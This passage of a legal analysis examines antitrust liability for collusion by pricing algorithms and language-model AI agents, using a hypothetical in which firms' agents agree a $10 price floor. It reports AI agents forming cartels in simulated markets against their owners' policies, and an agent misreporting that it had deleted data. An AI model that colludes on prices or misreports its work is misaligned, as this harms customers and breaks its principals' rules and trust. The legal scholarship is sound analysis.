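Sethi would avoid the question by treating intent as relevant only where it helps a court predict the effects of a practice. But the cases supporting that view are mostly civil, and *Gypsum* still governs prosecutions, so B's acceptance is a much safer basis for a damages claim than for a criminal charge. EU law largely avoids the difficulty because the European Commission can fine an undertaking for negligent as well as intentional infringements.

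### Collusion learned from prices alone

Harrington considers a different kind of program and reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that collusion by autonomous pricing programs does not violate Section 1. In Harrington's example, two online booksellers each adopt software that tries out pricing rules and keeps whichever earns most. Neither manager knows that the other has adopted such software, and neither could predict the result. The programs see only market data, such as past prices and sales, yet after a while both charge more than before.

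Harrington gives a small example of how this can happen. Each firm can charge a high or a low price. Each earns 4 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and its rival earns 1. Undercutting therefore pays unless the rival responds with low prices for long enough. One period of punishment only cancels the gain, because the firm earns 6 and then 2, the same total as earning 4 twice. After two periods of punishment, it has earned 10 instead of the 12 it would have earned had both firms kept their prices high.

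Harrington defines collusion as the use of such rewards and punishments to keep prices high, whether or not the firms have talked to each other. Programs can learn to do this. In an early version of the Calvano experiment, programs that started from competitive prices were using collusive rules more than half the time by the end. They took 165,000 periods on average to learn to collude, or about 115 days if they set one price a minute.

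Harrington thinks these firms escape liability under Section 1 because a court would find no communication and no mutual understanding between them. It would find no mutual understanding because the managers did not foresee the outcome and the programs, on one well-known philosophical view, process symbols without understanding them. Harrington accepts that others dispute that view but doubts that they would persuade a court.

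Harrington disagrees with Asil and Wollmann mostly because they assume different facts. Asil and Wollmann assume an email, and they accept that collusion through prices alone is lawful. Harrington assumes that the programs send no messages, but adds that programs would violate the Act if they coordinated through messages unrelated to competition. The reasoning in both articles suggests a violation on the facts of A and B.

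Harrington's position still contains a tension. If an agreement requires understanding, and software never understands, then an email between two programs should not create an agreement either. The rule about outward assent resolves this. Courts do not require proof that a sales manager understood his emails before they find an agreement in them, and they have no better reason to require it when the sender is software.

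### Proposals to reach collusion without messages

Current law leaves a large gap. The Claude sellers in Lee's experiment kept prices high without communicating, and Section 1 does not clearly prohibit that. Any proposal to close the gap must address the objection Stephen Breyer made as an appeals judge in 1988 that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react.

The difficulty is worst where there are few sellers. Sethi compares two markets of equal firms. In a market of a hundred, a firm that doubles its output takes about 1% of each rival's sales, while in a market of three it takes half. Every firm in the smaller market therefore has to think about retaliation, and a judge who forbade this would end up regulating prices. When petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard faced a price-fixing claim, they asked whether they were supposed to stop posting their prices, and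 the court accepted their point.

Harrington replies that the objection applies only if strategies can't be observed. Nobody can inspect a manager's real reasons for matching a price, but an investigator can feed invented market data to a pricing program and record what it does. Harrington would therefore ban outright pricing rules that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. Researchers would run programs in simulated markets to find the features that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive, then check that banning those features brought prices down. The legal basis would be the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement.

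Such a ban has to catch a much larger share of collusive rules than of competitive ones, and Harrington proposes the ratio of those two shares as a measure. Even with a good ratio, the ban can condemn many innocent firms if collusion is rare. If 50 of every 1,000 programs are collusive, a test that flags 80% of collusive programs and 10% of competitive ones would flag 40 collusive programs and 95 competitive ones. About 70% of the firms it caught would have done nothing wrong.

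Sethi builds on the idea of testing but argues that Section 1 already covers this conduct. Sethi reasons that tacit collusion is lawful only because courts cannot reliably prove it or devise a remedy, and that software removes both problems. Experts could test the program, and a court could then order the firm to retrain it, withhold rivals' past prices from it, or add a penalty for collusive strategies to its goal. Sethi would treat deploying a collusive program as the avoidable step that turns lawful tacit collusion into a tacit agreement.

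The experiments give this some support. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, hiding a rival's past prices from one AI agent removed most of the overcharge. But Sethi's argument also depends on the features that cause collusion being separate from those that make pricing software useful. Harrington had suggested this separation only as a first impression. In the Keppo tests, telling agents to consider future profit was enough to raise prices, and firms have many honest reasons to think ahead.

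The comparison with *Foley* is also weaker than it looks, because the host of that dinner communicated with his competitors and a firm that installs pricing software does not. A court would have to find an agreement in two separate decisions to install it. Courts have been reluctant to do this, and in 2025 one declined to infer an agreement even among hotels that subscribed to the same pricing service. The FTC has been cautious too. It accused Amazon of making more than $1 billion by using software called Project Nessie to predict when rivals' programs would follow a price increase, but it challenged that conduct under the FTC Act, not the Sherman Act.

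Schwartz (2026) argues in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* that antitrust law is the wrong tool for at least part of the problem. Many online sellers use simple programs that base their price on a competitor's. Two booksellers on Amazon once based their prices on each other's, one charging 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other 1.270589 times. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and at that rate a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Most cases are less extreme and harder to notice. If a learning program's competitors all match its price, it soon learns that it can charge what a monopolist would, because every other price in the market follows its own.

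The owner of a price-matching program has not agreed to collude and may not intend to, so Schwartz proposes a duty of care modelled on the duty to secure software against hackers. Sellers and the marketplaces that supply them with these programs would have to make sure that a program checks whether a lower price would earn more. Schwartz concedes that this would probably require new legislation and could push small sellers towards the same few suppliers. The duty regulates a design choice, which avoids Breyer's objection because a program could still watch rivals as long as it did not follow them blindly.

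Schwartz's proposal would do little about AI agents built on language models. An agent that considers cutting its price but decides against it because rivals would respond has made the check that Schwartz wants. Schwartz also regarded collusion between two sophisticated programs as beyond current technology, but that view is now hard to maintain given the results from simulated markets.

Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, finds the same gap in Europe, where no EU or national authority had punished collusion that programs learned by themselves. Brambilla would interpret Article 101 in light of its purpose and the new technology, so that such conduct could be a concerted practice. It could also be a restriction "by object", meaning one so harmful by nature that an authority need not prove its effects. The obstacle is *Suiker Unie*, which expressly leaves firms free to adapt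 to their rivals. A court would have to explain why a firm loses that freedom when software does the adapting. Brambilla's other suggestions, including design limits and compulsory audits, do not require a court to read "concerted" more broadly.

### Applying the tests to A, B and C

A's AI agent proposed a $10 price floor, B's accepted, and both then charged $10. If two people had done this, it would clearly be an unlawful agreement. In a US civil case, the only open question is whether software can be a party to an agreement, and the contract statutes and the rule about outward assent both suggest that it can. A criminal case is riskier because prosecutors must prove that the AI agents themselves had knowledge. In the EU, the authority could rely on the emails to find either an agreement or a concerted practice, without deciding which. Whether to attribute the AI agents' acts and knowledge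 to their owners is a separate decision.

A would still be at legal risk if B had refused. The FTC has used the FTC Act against firms that invited a rival to collude, though the rival did not accept.

A court could still find that C joined an agreement despite its refusal. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement largely because the distributors then did what the letter proposed. A plaintiff would argue that C likewise received a plan and carried it out. Under *Foley*, a show of indifference does not protect a firm that coordinates in private.

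C has the stronger argument in the United States. The plaintiff needs evidence that tends to rule out independent action, and a written refusal suggests that C did act independently. So does the timing, since C changed its price only after the public prices had changed.

C's profits do not show whether it joined an agreement either. Suppose each unit costs C $8. At $10, it earns $2 million on a million units. At $9.90, it would earn more if it sold 53,000 extra units, about 1% of what A and B sell between them. A plaintiff could argue that only a conspirator would pass up that gain, but C would also pass it up if it expected A and B to cut their prices in response, and keeping its price at $10 for that reason is lawful tacit collusion.

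C is more exposed in the EU. Its AI agent received a rival's pricing plan, and C stayed in the market and then charged the price in the plan. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that receives such information is presumed to have accepted it and adapted its conduct, unless the firm clearly replies that it does not want the information. C's refusal may not count as such a reply, because turning down a deal is not quite the same as objecting to the information, and C did not report the email to anyone. EU courts also give weight to how the other participants understood a firm's position. A and B had C's refusal in writing, but they then saw C charge $10 for ten months.

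An expert could test whether A's email influenced C's AI agent by running the same decision many times, which would be impossible with a sales manager. The expert would give the agent the same price history in every run, include A's email in its records in half of them, and compare how often and how soon it moves to $10. This would require the exact model version, prompt and settings, and enough runs to account for variation in the model's answers to the same prompt. If the email made no difference, C could use the result to rebut the EU presumption. If the email made the agent quicker or more willing to raise its price, that would be strong evidence of a concerted practice. It would be weaker evidence in the United States, where a firm can be influenced by a message without having agreed to anything.

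If C is outside the agreement, its customers have still overpaid by $1 million. Under EU law, they may be able to recover that from A and B, because the Court of Justice held in *Kone* (2014) that national law may not automatically bar an outsider's customers from suing a cartel that pushed up the outsider's price. US courts are divided over whether to allow such claims.

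## How the law treats a firm whose employee fixes prices against policy

If a court finds that the emails between A and B made an unlawful agreement, A can still argue that the agreement was not its own act because it had a policy against contact with rivals. Firms have made that argument about disobedient employees for more than a century, and courts in the United States, the UK and the EU have mostly rejected it. These cases are the natural comparison for AI agents because in many of them the firm forbade the conduct, did not know about it and kept the money.

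### From civil wrongs to crimes

Employers have long had to pay for harm that employees cause on the job. But William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on English law, wrote that a corporation could not commit a crime, though its members could.

US law abandoned that view in 1909, when the Supreme Court decided *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States*. The railway had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to refund five cents of that to keep a Detroit sugar dealer from shipping by water instead. Such refunds were a federal crime. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $1,000 on each of six counts and the railway $18,000 on each, which brought the railway's total to $108,000.

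The railway objected that neither its directors nor its shareholders had authorised a crime, and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court replied that the managers had authority to set rates, that the company profited from how they used it, and that a company can act only through people. In civil cases, employers were already liable for what employees did in the course of their work, even against express orders. The Court called extending this rule to crimes "only a step farther". It also had a practical reason to do so, because the government had been unable to stop refunds while only individuals faced punishment and the railways kept the business.

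That decision rested on the Elkins Act of 1903, which expressly treated an employee's act as the railway's own. The Sherman Act has no such provision, so a court that wanted the same rule for cartels had to derive it from that Act's purpose.

### The hotel buyer who disobeyed

The fullest attempt to do so is *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Despite the case's name, the company that appealed was Western International Hotels.

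Hotels, restaurants and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions to the city. It asked suppliers to contribute 1% of their revenue from member hotels. To help collect the money, the hotels agreed to favour suppliers that paid and to buy less from those that did not. The court treated this boycott as illegal per se, as it would price fixing.

Western's president testified that the scheme was against company policy. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant had twice told the hotel's purchasing agent to take no part in the boycott. The purchasing agent confirmed this, but admitted he had threatened a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business unless it paid. He said he had disobeyed out of anger and resentment towards the supplier's representative.

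The trial judge told the jury that a company is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their employment. The judge defined such conduct as acts "in the corporation's behalf in performance of the agent's general line of work", including acts that outsiders could reasonably assume the employee had authority to do. The judge added that the company was responsible even if the conduct was "contrary to their actual instructions or contrary to the corporation's stated policies". Western objected only to this last part of the instruction. The jury convicted Western, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction.

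The appeals judges began with the Sherman Act itself, which Congress had aimed mainly at businesses and had expressly applied to corporations. They therefore thought it reasonable to assume that Congress wanted firms to answer for the people who run their affairs. They added that courts impose this kind of liability more readily when an offence does not require specific intent, and that the Sherman Act "is aimed at consequences". *Gypsum* weakened this last argument six years later by requiring proof of intent in criminal cases. It did not affect the judges' other reasons, which are about how companies work.

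One of those reasons is the pressure to make a profit. Owners put it on managers, who pass it down to their staff, which makes violations likely. The same people would have to give up profits to follow a general direction to obey the Sherman Act, so the judges considered such directions "the least likely to be taken seriously". This reasoning fits a sales team with a quarterly target much better than it fits the Portland buyer, who claimed to have a grudge and whose hotel had little to gain from one supplier's contribution.

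Cartels also commonly involve large, decentralised firms that spread decisions across many people, and they run for a long time, so the individuals responsible are hard to find. The judges thought that senior managers had probably helped to make the underlying decisions, or had at least learned of them. If a company could escape liability by pointing to a disobedient subordinate, those managers would have a strong incentive to arrange for one to take the blame.

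Fining or imprisoning an employee also leaves the company with the profits, and the court called the punishment of individuals "peculiarly ineffective as a deterrent" for this kind of offence.

Finally, the court wanted to give owners a reason to supervise. A firm that faces conviction whatever its handbook says has a reason to check whether employees follow it, which it would not need to do if producing the handbook were enough to avoid conviction.

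Prosecutors had also charged Western's hotel manager, who was acquitted. Western argued that evidence about him could no longer count against the company. The court disagreed, because what he did and said in the course of his job bound the company whether or not it was enough to convict him. A company can therefore be guilty of a cartel offence even if the jury clears the employee.

### Whether enforcing a policy is a defence

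The Ninth Circuit held that Western could not clear itself by issuing general instructions without trying to enforce them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". The risks were obvious because this man bought all the hotel's supplies and had complete authority over where to buy them, so nobody was better placed to add the hotel's buying power to the boycott. Western had told him twice not to take part, but there was no sign that anyone had checked whether he obeyed.

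The court stated its general rule without an exception for firms whose enforcement matches the risks, though that remark seems to imply one, and later courts have followed the rule. In *United States v. Basic Construction Co.* (1983), the company was charged, according to Leagle, with conspiring in April 1978 to rig bids for state road-paving contracts. It argued that two fairly minor employees had done this without senior managers' knowledge and against a policy that it strictly enforced. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. It approved an instruction that let the jury consider the policy only as evidence of whether the employees had meant to benefit the company. It also rejected an argument that, after *Gypsum*, prosecutors had to prove that the company had an intent separate from that of its employees.

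A policy can therefore help a defendant, but not often. A jury might reason that an employee who risked dismissal by defying a well-enforced ban was probably pursuing some private end. But rigging a bid usually wins work for the firm, and most juries will infer that the employee intended this. In 1989 a third appeals court upheld the conviction of the film studio Twentieth Century Fox for breaching an antitrust court order. The court held that a compliance programme, however extensive, did not protect the company when employees acting within their authority broke the law.

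The basic rule is still in everyday use. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.2 Liability of Corporations*, a model instruction for civil juries updated in August 2026, a company is responsible for what its employees and other legal agents do within the scope of their authority. The instruction has no exception for acts that violate company policy.

### Where the employer's liability ends

The employee's act has to be part of the kind of work he or she does. The Portland buyer misused a job he really had. If the hotel's night porter had phoned a rival hotel and agreed on room rates, the hotel would have had a good defence, since porters do not set rates and no outsider would suppose they do. A firm's liability is also generally narrower for independent contractors than for staff.

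A firm is criminally liable only if the employee also meant to benefit it. An archived 2015 edition of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* explains that this need not be the employee's only motive and that the firm need not have profited. Its example is a 1985 appeal by Automated Medical Laboratories, which blamed an offence on the personal ambition of a subsidiary's employee. The court upheld the company's conviction because the employee's advancement depended on the company doing well and avoiding trouble with its regulator. On that reasoning, a salesman who fixes prices to earn a bonus is also acting to benefit his firm.

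This requirement protects companies from liability when employees act against their interests. In *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1962), employees had falsified records to help a different oil producer, and the appeals court overturned their employer's conviction.

The Portland buyer is hard to fit into this rule. The Ninth Circuit repeated the requirement in a footnote but never explained how a man who said he acted from pique had met it. Perhaps his grudge against the supplier's representative coincided with the hotel's interests, since he made the threat in the hotel's name and in support of a scheme to bring convention business to Portland. The jury was also free to disbelieve his account of his motive.

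Civil plaintiffs may not need to show that the employee intended to benefit the employer. In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court based liability on apparent authority, which is the authority that a firm or other principal leads outsiders to believe someone has.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit with over 90,000 members, published a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and had just won an important customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the Society's subcommittee on such devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the Society whether a cutoff with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The chairman then prepared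 the reply, which went out on the Society's stationery and in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen passed this on to customers. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

The two men were helping McDonnell & Miller, and the Society gained nothing. At oral argument, the Society's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that he did not object to holding a company liable when its employees thought they were helping it, and he counted *Hilton* as such a case, but he wanted liability to extend no further.

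Five justices went further, reasoning that the letter did damage because customers trusted the Society's reputation, whatever the two men intended. They also reasoned that the Society was in the best position to prevent a repetition.

The justices rejected a rule that would have made the Society liable only if it had ratified its volunteers' conduct, meaning approved it afterwards. Under such a rule, the Society could have protected itself by knowing as little as possible about that conduct, and a firm could do the same by leaving its pricing unsupervised. The justices also saw no reason to require that the volunteers intended to benefit the Society, because the harm to competition was the same either way.

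Justice Lewis Powell, writing for three dissenters, pointed out that no earlier antitrust decision had imposed triple damages based on apparent authority alone. Older case law gave some support for his position. A law review comment, *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability*, recounts that in 1889, a year before the Sherman Act, the Supreme Court had refused to hold a railway liable for an employee's fraud that could not benefit it. The Court abandoned that rule only in 1929. Powell also regarded triple damages as a punishment, which courts do not normally impose on a principal that neither approved the wrong nor gained from it. The majority replied that triple damages also compensate victims and deter violations.

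*Hydrolevel* is a civil decision. In a criminal case, prosecutors still have to show that the employee meant to benefit the company. This difference will rarely matter in price-fixing cases, because a higher price nearly always benefits the employer and a jury can infer the employee's intent from that.

Prosecutors can also choose not to charge a company that could be convicted. Under the Justice Department's 2015 manual, charges may be inappropriate when a company with a robust compliance programme suffers "the single isolated act of a rogue employee". The manual was stricter about antitrust, on the ground that antitrust violations go to the heart of a company's business. Until 2019, the Department's Antitrust Division gave companies no credit for compliance programmes when deciding whether to charge them.

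### The United Kingdom and the European Union

For a few years in the early 1990s, English courts accepted the defence that American courts had refused. Several suppliers of ready-mixed concrete were under court orders not to make restrictive agreements. Local managers made one despite an express ban from their employers, and shared out future opportunities to supply concrete. The Independent reported that two companies did not contest contempt of court charges and were fined in 1990. Two others fought the charges and won in the Court of Appeal. The first two then appealed as well.

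The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, reports that the Court of Appeal cleared a company in 1991 because it had expressly forbidden the conduct, had reasonable systems for monitoring its employee, and had not given him apparent authority to make the agreement. In 1993 the court widened the defence by no longer insisting on monitoring in every case, so a genuine ban could be enough if the employee also lacked apparent authority. The judges' underlying idea was that a company could not be party to an agreement unless its senior management had in some sense consented. Solicitors began to offer clients compliance manuals, training seminars and videos.

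In November 1994 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that a company can be liable for an agreement its employees make even if it has forbidden them to make it. The case was *Director General of Fair Trading v Pioneer Concrete (UK) Ltd*, reported in 1995 and usually called *Ready Mixed Concrete (No 2)* by lawyers. The Lords reasoned that a company carries on its business through what employees do in the course of their employment, so the only consent that counted was that of the employees who could put the agreement into effect and did so. A ban or a compliance programme could reduce the penalty but did not affect liability. Lord Templeman also called the fines "derisory". In August 1995 the Restrictive Practices Court imposed record fines on 17 ready-mixed concrete companies, according to the Construction Industry Law Letter's *Ready Mixed Concrete Cartels*.

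*The Limits of Prohibition* (1995), in the *Journal of Financial Crime*, criticized the Lords' decision as a prime example of public policy overriding what many would consider sound legal reasoning. The criticism has some merit, because the Court of Appeal had asked who agreed to what, as a court would in a contract case, while the Lords were largely concerned with making the orders effective. But under the Court of Appeal's approach, a company could have kept the profits of a cartel if it had circulated a memo forbidding employees to take part.

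The decision is a narrow precedent. It concerned contempt of court, and the Law Gazette notes that the Lords relied on earlier cases about companies that breached injunctions and did not consider companies' liability for what their employees do more generally.

The UK has had a competition statute modelled on EU law since 2000, so the EU rule is the more useful guide in both places. That rule comes from the European Court of Justice's *SA Musique Diffusion française and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1983), an appeal against the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 December 1979* (1979). The Commission had fined distributors of hi-fi equipment made by Pioneer, a firm unrelated to the concrete company, for working together to keep cheaper German and British stock out of France. The Court held that the Commission could fine an undertaking for the actions of a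 person authorised to act for it, even if its partners and principal managers had neither acted nor known of the infringement.

A company can be liable for taking part in a cartel even if it never authorised anyone to join one. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), a case about three Slovak banks that had acted together against a competitor, the Court held that the competition authority did not have to show that a bank's official representative had taken part, or had given the employee who went to the meeting a mandate to do so. Liability depends on whether the employee was there on the bank's business.

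### Whether it is fair to punish a careful firm

Many legal scholars think the American rule goes too far. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, argues that holding a company guilty of its employees' crimes contradicts the core ethical values of Anglo-American criminal law, and that the 1909 decision was a serious mistake. A criminal conviction ordinarily expresses blame. If a company banned price fixing, trained its staff and checked their work, and an employee still got around all of it, it is hard to see what the company is to blame for. Shareholders then bear the fine, though they had even less to do with the offence.

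Critics also doubt that convicting the company achieves much. A company cannot go to prison, so a conviction mainly costs it money, as a lawsuit does. Its customers can already sue for three times their losses. If the threat of those suits does not lead a firm to supervise its staff, adding a fine may not either.

The Ninth Circuit acknowledged in *Hilton* that commentators had "argued forcefully" along these lines, but answered that the choice belonged to legislators, who had repeatedly made companies criminally liable because they thought it necessary. It added that companies fight hard to avoid conviction, particularly under the Sherman Act, which suggests that the threat does influence them.

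The second answer is weaker than it looks, because customers who sue after a conviction can use it as evidence that the company broke the law. Companies that fight a prosecution are therefore partly fighting the civil liability that critics consider sufficient. A better answer is that lawsuits deter only if victims discover the cartel, and people who overpay by 10% rarely know it, whereas prosecutors can search offices and compel testimony. This shows why public enforcement is needed, but not that the penalty must be criminal. The European Commission uses administrative fines.

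The courts' answer to the complaint about fairness is also incomplete. *New York Central* stressed that the company profited and had entrusted the managers with their power. Those are good reasons to make even a careful company give up its gains and compensate its customers, but less convincing reasons to convict it of a crime. *Hilton* did not really test the point, because Western had done little beyond giving instructions. *Basic Construction* came closer, because the company said it had strictly enforced its policy and it still lost. In practice, the law deals with much of the unfairness after conviction, by reducing the penalty for companies that have a good compliance programme.

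### The same case with sales managers

If sales managers had written the emails in the invented case, A and B would have few grounds to contest liability. Setting prices is part of a sales manager's job. Because the $10 floor was profitable for both firms, a jury would readily infer that the managers meant to benefit their firms, even if each mainly wanted a bonus.

A's written policy would not protect it from liability in any of the three jurisdictions. A might still quote the Ninth Circuit's remark about enforcement and argue that its monitoring matched the risks. But its price rose by 11% and stayed there for ten months before anybody found the emails, and a court would ask why such a large and lasting increase had not led someone to investigate sooner.

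B could escape a US conviction only if its manager had been working against it, for instance because A's manager had bribed him to accept. The extra $2 million that B earned would make that hard for a jury to believe. Even if the jury did believe it, B's customers could cite *Hydrolevel* in a civil suit, since A had good reason to think that B's sales manager could speak for B on prices. B would reply that its customers, unlike Hydrolevel's, had not relied on anything the manager said. That reply has some force, but the Supreme Court wanted to make organisations supervise the people who speak for them, and that reasoning applies to B as well.

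C would gain nothing from disowning its manager, because its case turns on whether his conduct was lawful, not on who employed him.

With human managers, a prosecutor would also have little trouble proving knowledge. A's manager would have known that he was proposing a price floor to a rival, and under *New York Central* a court could attribute that knowledge to A.

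## Decide whether the same rule binds the owner of an AI agent

If A's sales manager had sent the email proposing a $10 floor, A would be liable even if its handbook forbade it. But an AI agent sent the email, and A's lawyers will argue that the cases on disobedient employees apply only to people. A court could treat the agent like an employee, whose acts on the job count as the firm's. It could also treat the agent like an independent contractor, an outside business whose wrongs the client is not usually liable for. Or it could treat the agent as a tool, in which case A sent the email itself.

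A would probably owe its customers damages whichever label the court chose. The label matters more in deciding whether A's precautions can spare it liability altogether and whether a prosecutor can show that A knew about the deal.

### The AI agent as an employee

This would be the simplest rule to apply. Setting prices was the AI agent's assigned work and the floor made money for A, so both parts of the usual test point to liability. A prosecutor would benefit even more, because the court could also attribute the AI agent's knowledge to A.

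US agency law does not currently treat AI programs as legal agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of case law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship to which two persons consent. One of its comments adds that computer programs cannot be legal agents and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that the comment describes only the position "at present", and that it cites a single article and omits earlier scholars who disagreed.

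Kolt uses agency law to describe what tends to go wrong when anyone delegates, and does not try to apply it directly to software. The delegate knows things that the principal does not, has to interpret incomplete instructions, may serve someone else's interests and may pass the work on. A's case had the same gap in knowledge, since the emails sat in the AI agent's records for ten months before any person read them.

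Cheong, Hua and colleagues are more sceptical in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. A legal agent owes its principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and they collect evidence that AI agents cannot reliably provide any of these. One AI agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but the names were still in the text it was working from. Models also miss more instructions as the number of constraints grows. Trainers, hosts, software developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so it is unclear to whom it should be loyal.

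These reasons support supervising an AI agent more strongly than they support releasing its owner from liability. A legal agent owes the four duties to the principal, whereas an employer is liable to outsiders for price fixing. The hotel buyer in *Hilton* disobeyed his manager twice, and the hotel was still liable. Cheong and colleagues also argue mainly against proposals to treat the AI provider as the employer. A firm that deploys an AI agent to set the firm's own prices fits that role much more clearly.

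A narrower difficulty is that vicarious liability requires someone to have committed a wrong, and software cannot commit an offence under the Sherman Act. A court using the employee rule would have to treat the AI agent as a person when it sent the email, even though the victims could not sue it as one.

### The AI agent as an independent contractor

In *VM Remonts* (2016), the leading EU case on contractors, an outside helper rigged a bid without its client's knowledge. *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet delivered on 3 December 2015* (Wathelet, 2015) set out the facts for the Court of Justice. The Latvian city of Jūrmala had invited bids to supply food to schools. One bidder, Pārtikas kompānija, set its own prices and hired a legal services firm to help with the paperwork. That firm subcontracted the job to MMD lietas.

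MMD lietas had also agreed to prepare two competitors' bids, but did not tell Pārtikas. An MMD lietas employee used Pārtikas's draft as a starting point, pricing the second bid about 5% below it and the third 5% below the second. The Latvian competition authority fined all three companies. A regional court cleared Pārtikas, and Latvia's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice when a firm is responsible for the actions of a contractor like this.

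Wathelet, whose role was to advise the judges before they ruled, proposed a presumption that the client is liable. The client could rebut it by showing that the contractor had gone beyond its task, that the client had chosen and supervised it carefully, and that on discovering the infringement the client had publicly distanced itself or told the authorities. The judges did not adopt the presumption, as the title of Steptoe's *We're not together* hints. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors*, they held that a company is liable for an independent service provider only in one of these situations:

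- The provider was in fact working under the company's direction or control.
- The company knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and meant to contribute to them.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

Eubelius' *An undertaking is not automatically liable for violations of competition law* notes that a contractor's lack of autonomy can show that the client controlled it. A would reply that its AI agent had plenty of autonomy, since it decided by itself to email B and C. But the AI agent had no business of its own. A wrote its goal, could switch it off at any time, and took all the profits and losses.

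The EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, gave those facts more weight in *voestalpine* (2015). It held a wire company liable for a sales representative who acted in its name and bore none of the economic risk, even without proof that the company knew what he was doing. Wathelet adds that setting prices was part of the representative's job, whereas MMD lietas was only supposed to draft documents. A's AI agent is closer to the representative, so A would probably be liable on the ground of control.

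Nobody at A knew of the deal, which rules out the second situation. The third is the only rule under any of the three labels that could let a careful owner escape liability. A could hardly call the emails unforeseeable, because it had a policy against this kind of contact and AI agents given only a profit goal had formed cartels in published tests. Whether A was "prepared to accept the risk" would depend on what it did with that knowledge. It has a fair argument that it was not if it put the ban in the agent's prompt and had someone read the outgoing messages, but almost no argument if the ban existed only in a staff handbook.

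The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells considers this last condition a less satisfactory part of the judgment. It is hard to apply to AI agents because everyone who deploys a language model accepts some risk that it will misbehave. Depending on how strictly an authority interprets the condition, it could make every owner liable or hardly any.

Treating AI agents as contractors would also reward owners for not controlling them. Clients escape liability for contractors largely because they do not control how the work is done. Kolt quotes the scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that the operators of AI programs could therefore avoid liability "by failing to control" them. A firm in A's position would be best protected if it wrote a short prompt, granted wide permissions and never read the messages.

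In a US civil case, the label might not help A anyway, since the society in *Hydrolevel* was liable for the acts of volunteers who were not its employees. B's AI agent received the proposal from A's email account, which is at least as good a reason to think A approved it as there was to think the society approved what its volunteers did.

### The AI agent as a tool

Calling the AI agent a tool avoids most of these problems. If software is a tool of whoever uses it, then A proposed the floor and B accepted it, and no court has to decide what kind of worker the AI agent was. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also treats software this way, but it allows for the possibility of programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and leaves courts to adapt the Act if they arrive.

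Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, defend the tool view. They apply agency law "only by analogy", as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet when designing software, because software cannot consent to a relationship or fear a penalty. They also worry that speaking of AI agents as if they were human agents could lead to legal personhood for software, which could then shield the companies behind it from liability.

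Air Canada has already tried something like that shield. In 2022, its chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required him to ask first. It argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and awarded him $812.02. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from "a static page or a chatbot".

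*Moffatt* is a tribunal's decision on a small claim and does not bind the courts. The airline's chatbot was also answering a customer on the airline's own site, whereas A's AI agent was writing to competitors, which A had forbidden its staff to do. But the airline had not authorised its chatbot's promise either, and the tribunal still held it liable.

A larger case from Singapore, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), shows a limit of the tool view. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange left its order book almost empty. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to quote a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in such conditions. The exchange's system then forced other customers to buy at around that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Nobody at either company knew of the trades as they happened. The exchange cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

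The exchange argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. Only programs were involved at the moment of sale, so the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. A majority chose that of the programmer who wrote B2C2's software. He had set the fallback price as a safeguard and had not known that anyone would trade at it by mistake, so B2C2 won.

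In *Quoine*, the programs made contracts that bound both companies without anyone's knowledge, which supports treating the emails as the acts of A and B. But the same reasoning means that A and B lacked guilty knowledge, because the people who configured their AI agents had no idea that a price floor would follow. The trial judge stressed that the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and suggested that the law might develop differently for a computer with something like a mind of its own. A prosecutor would ask a court to take up that suggestion in a case where a language model writes that price fixing is illegal and then proposes it.

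### Whether the courts' reasons carry over

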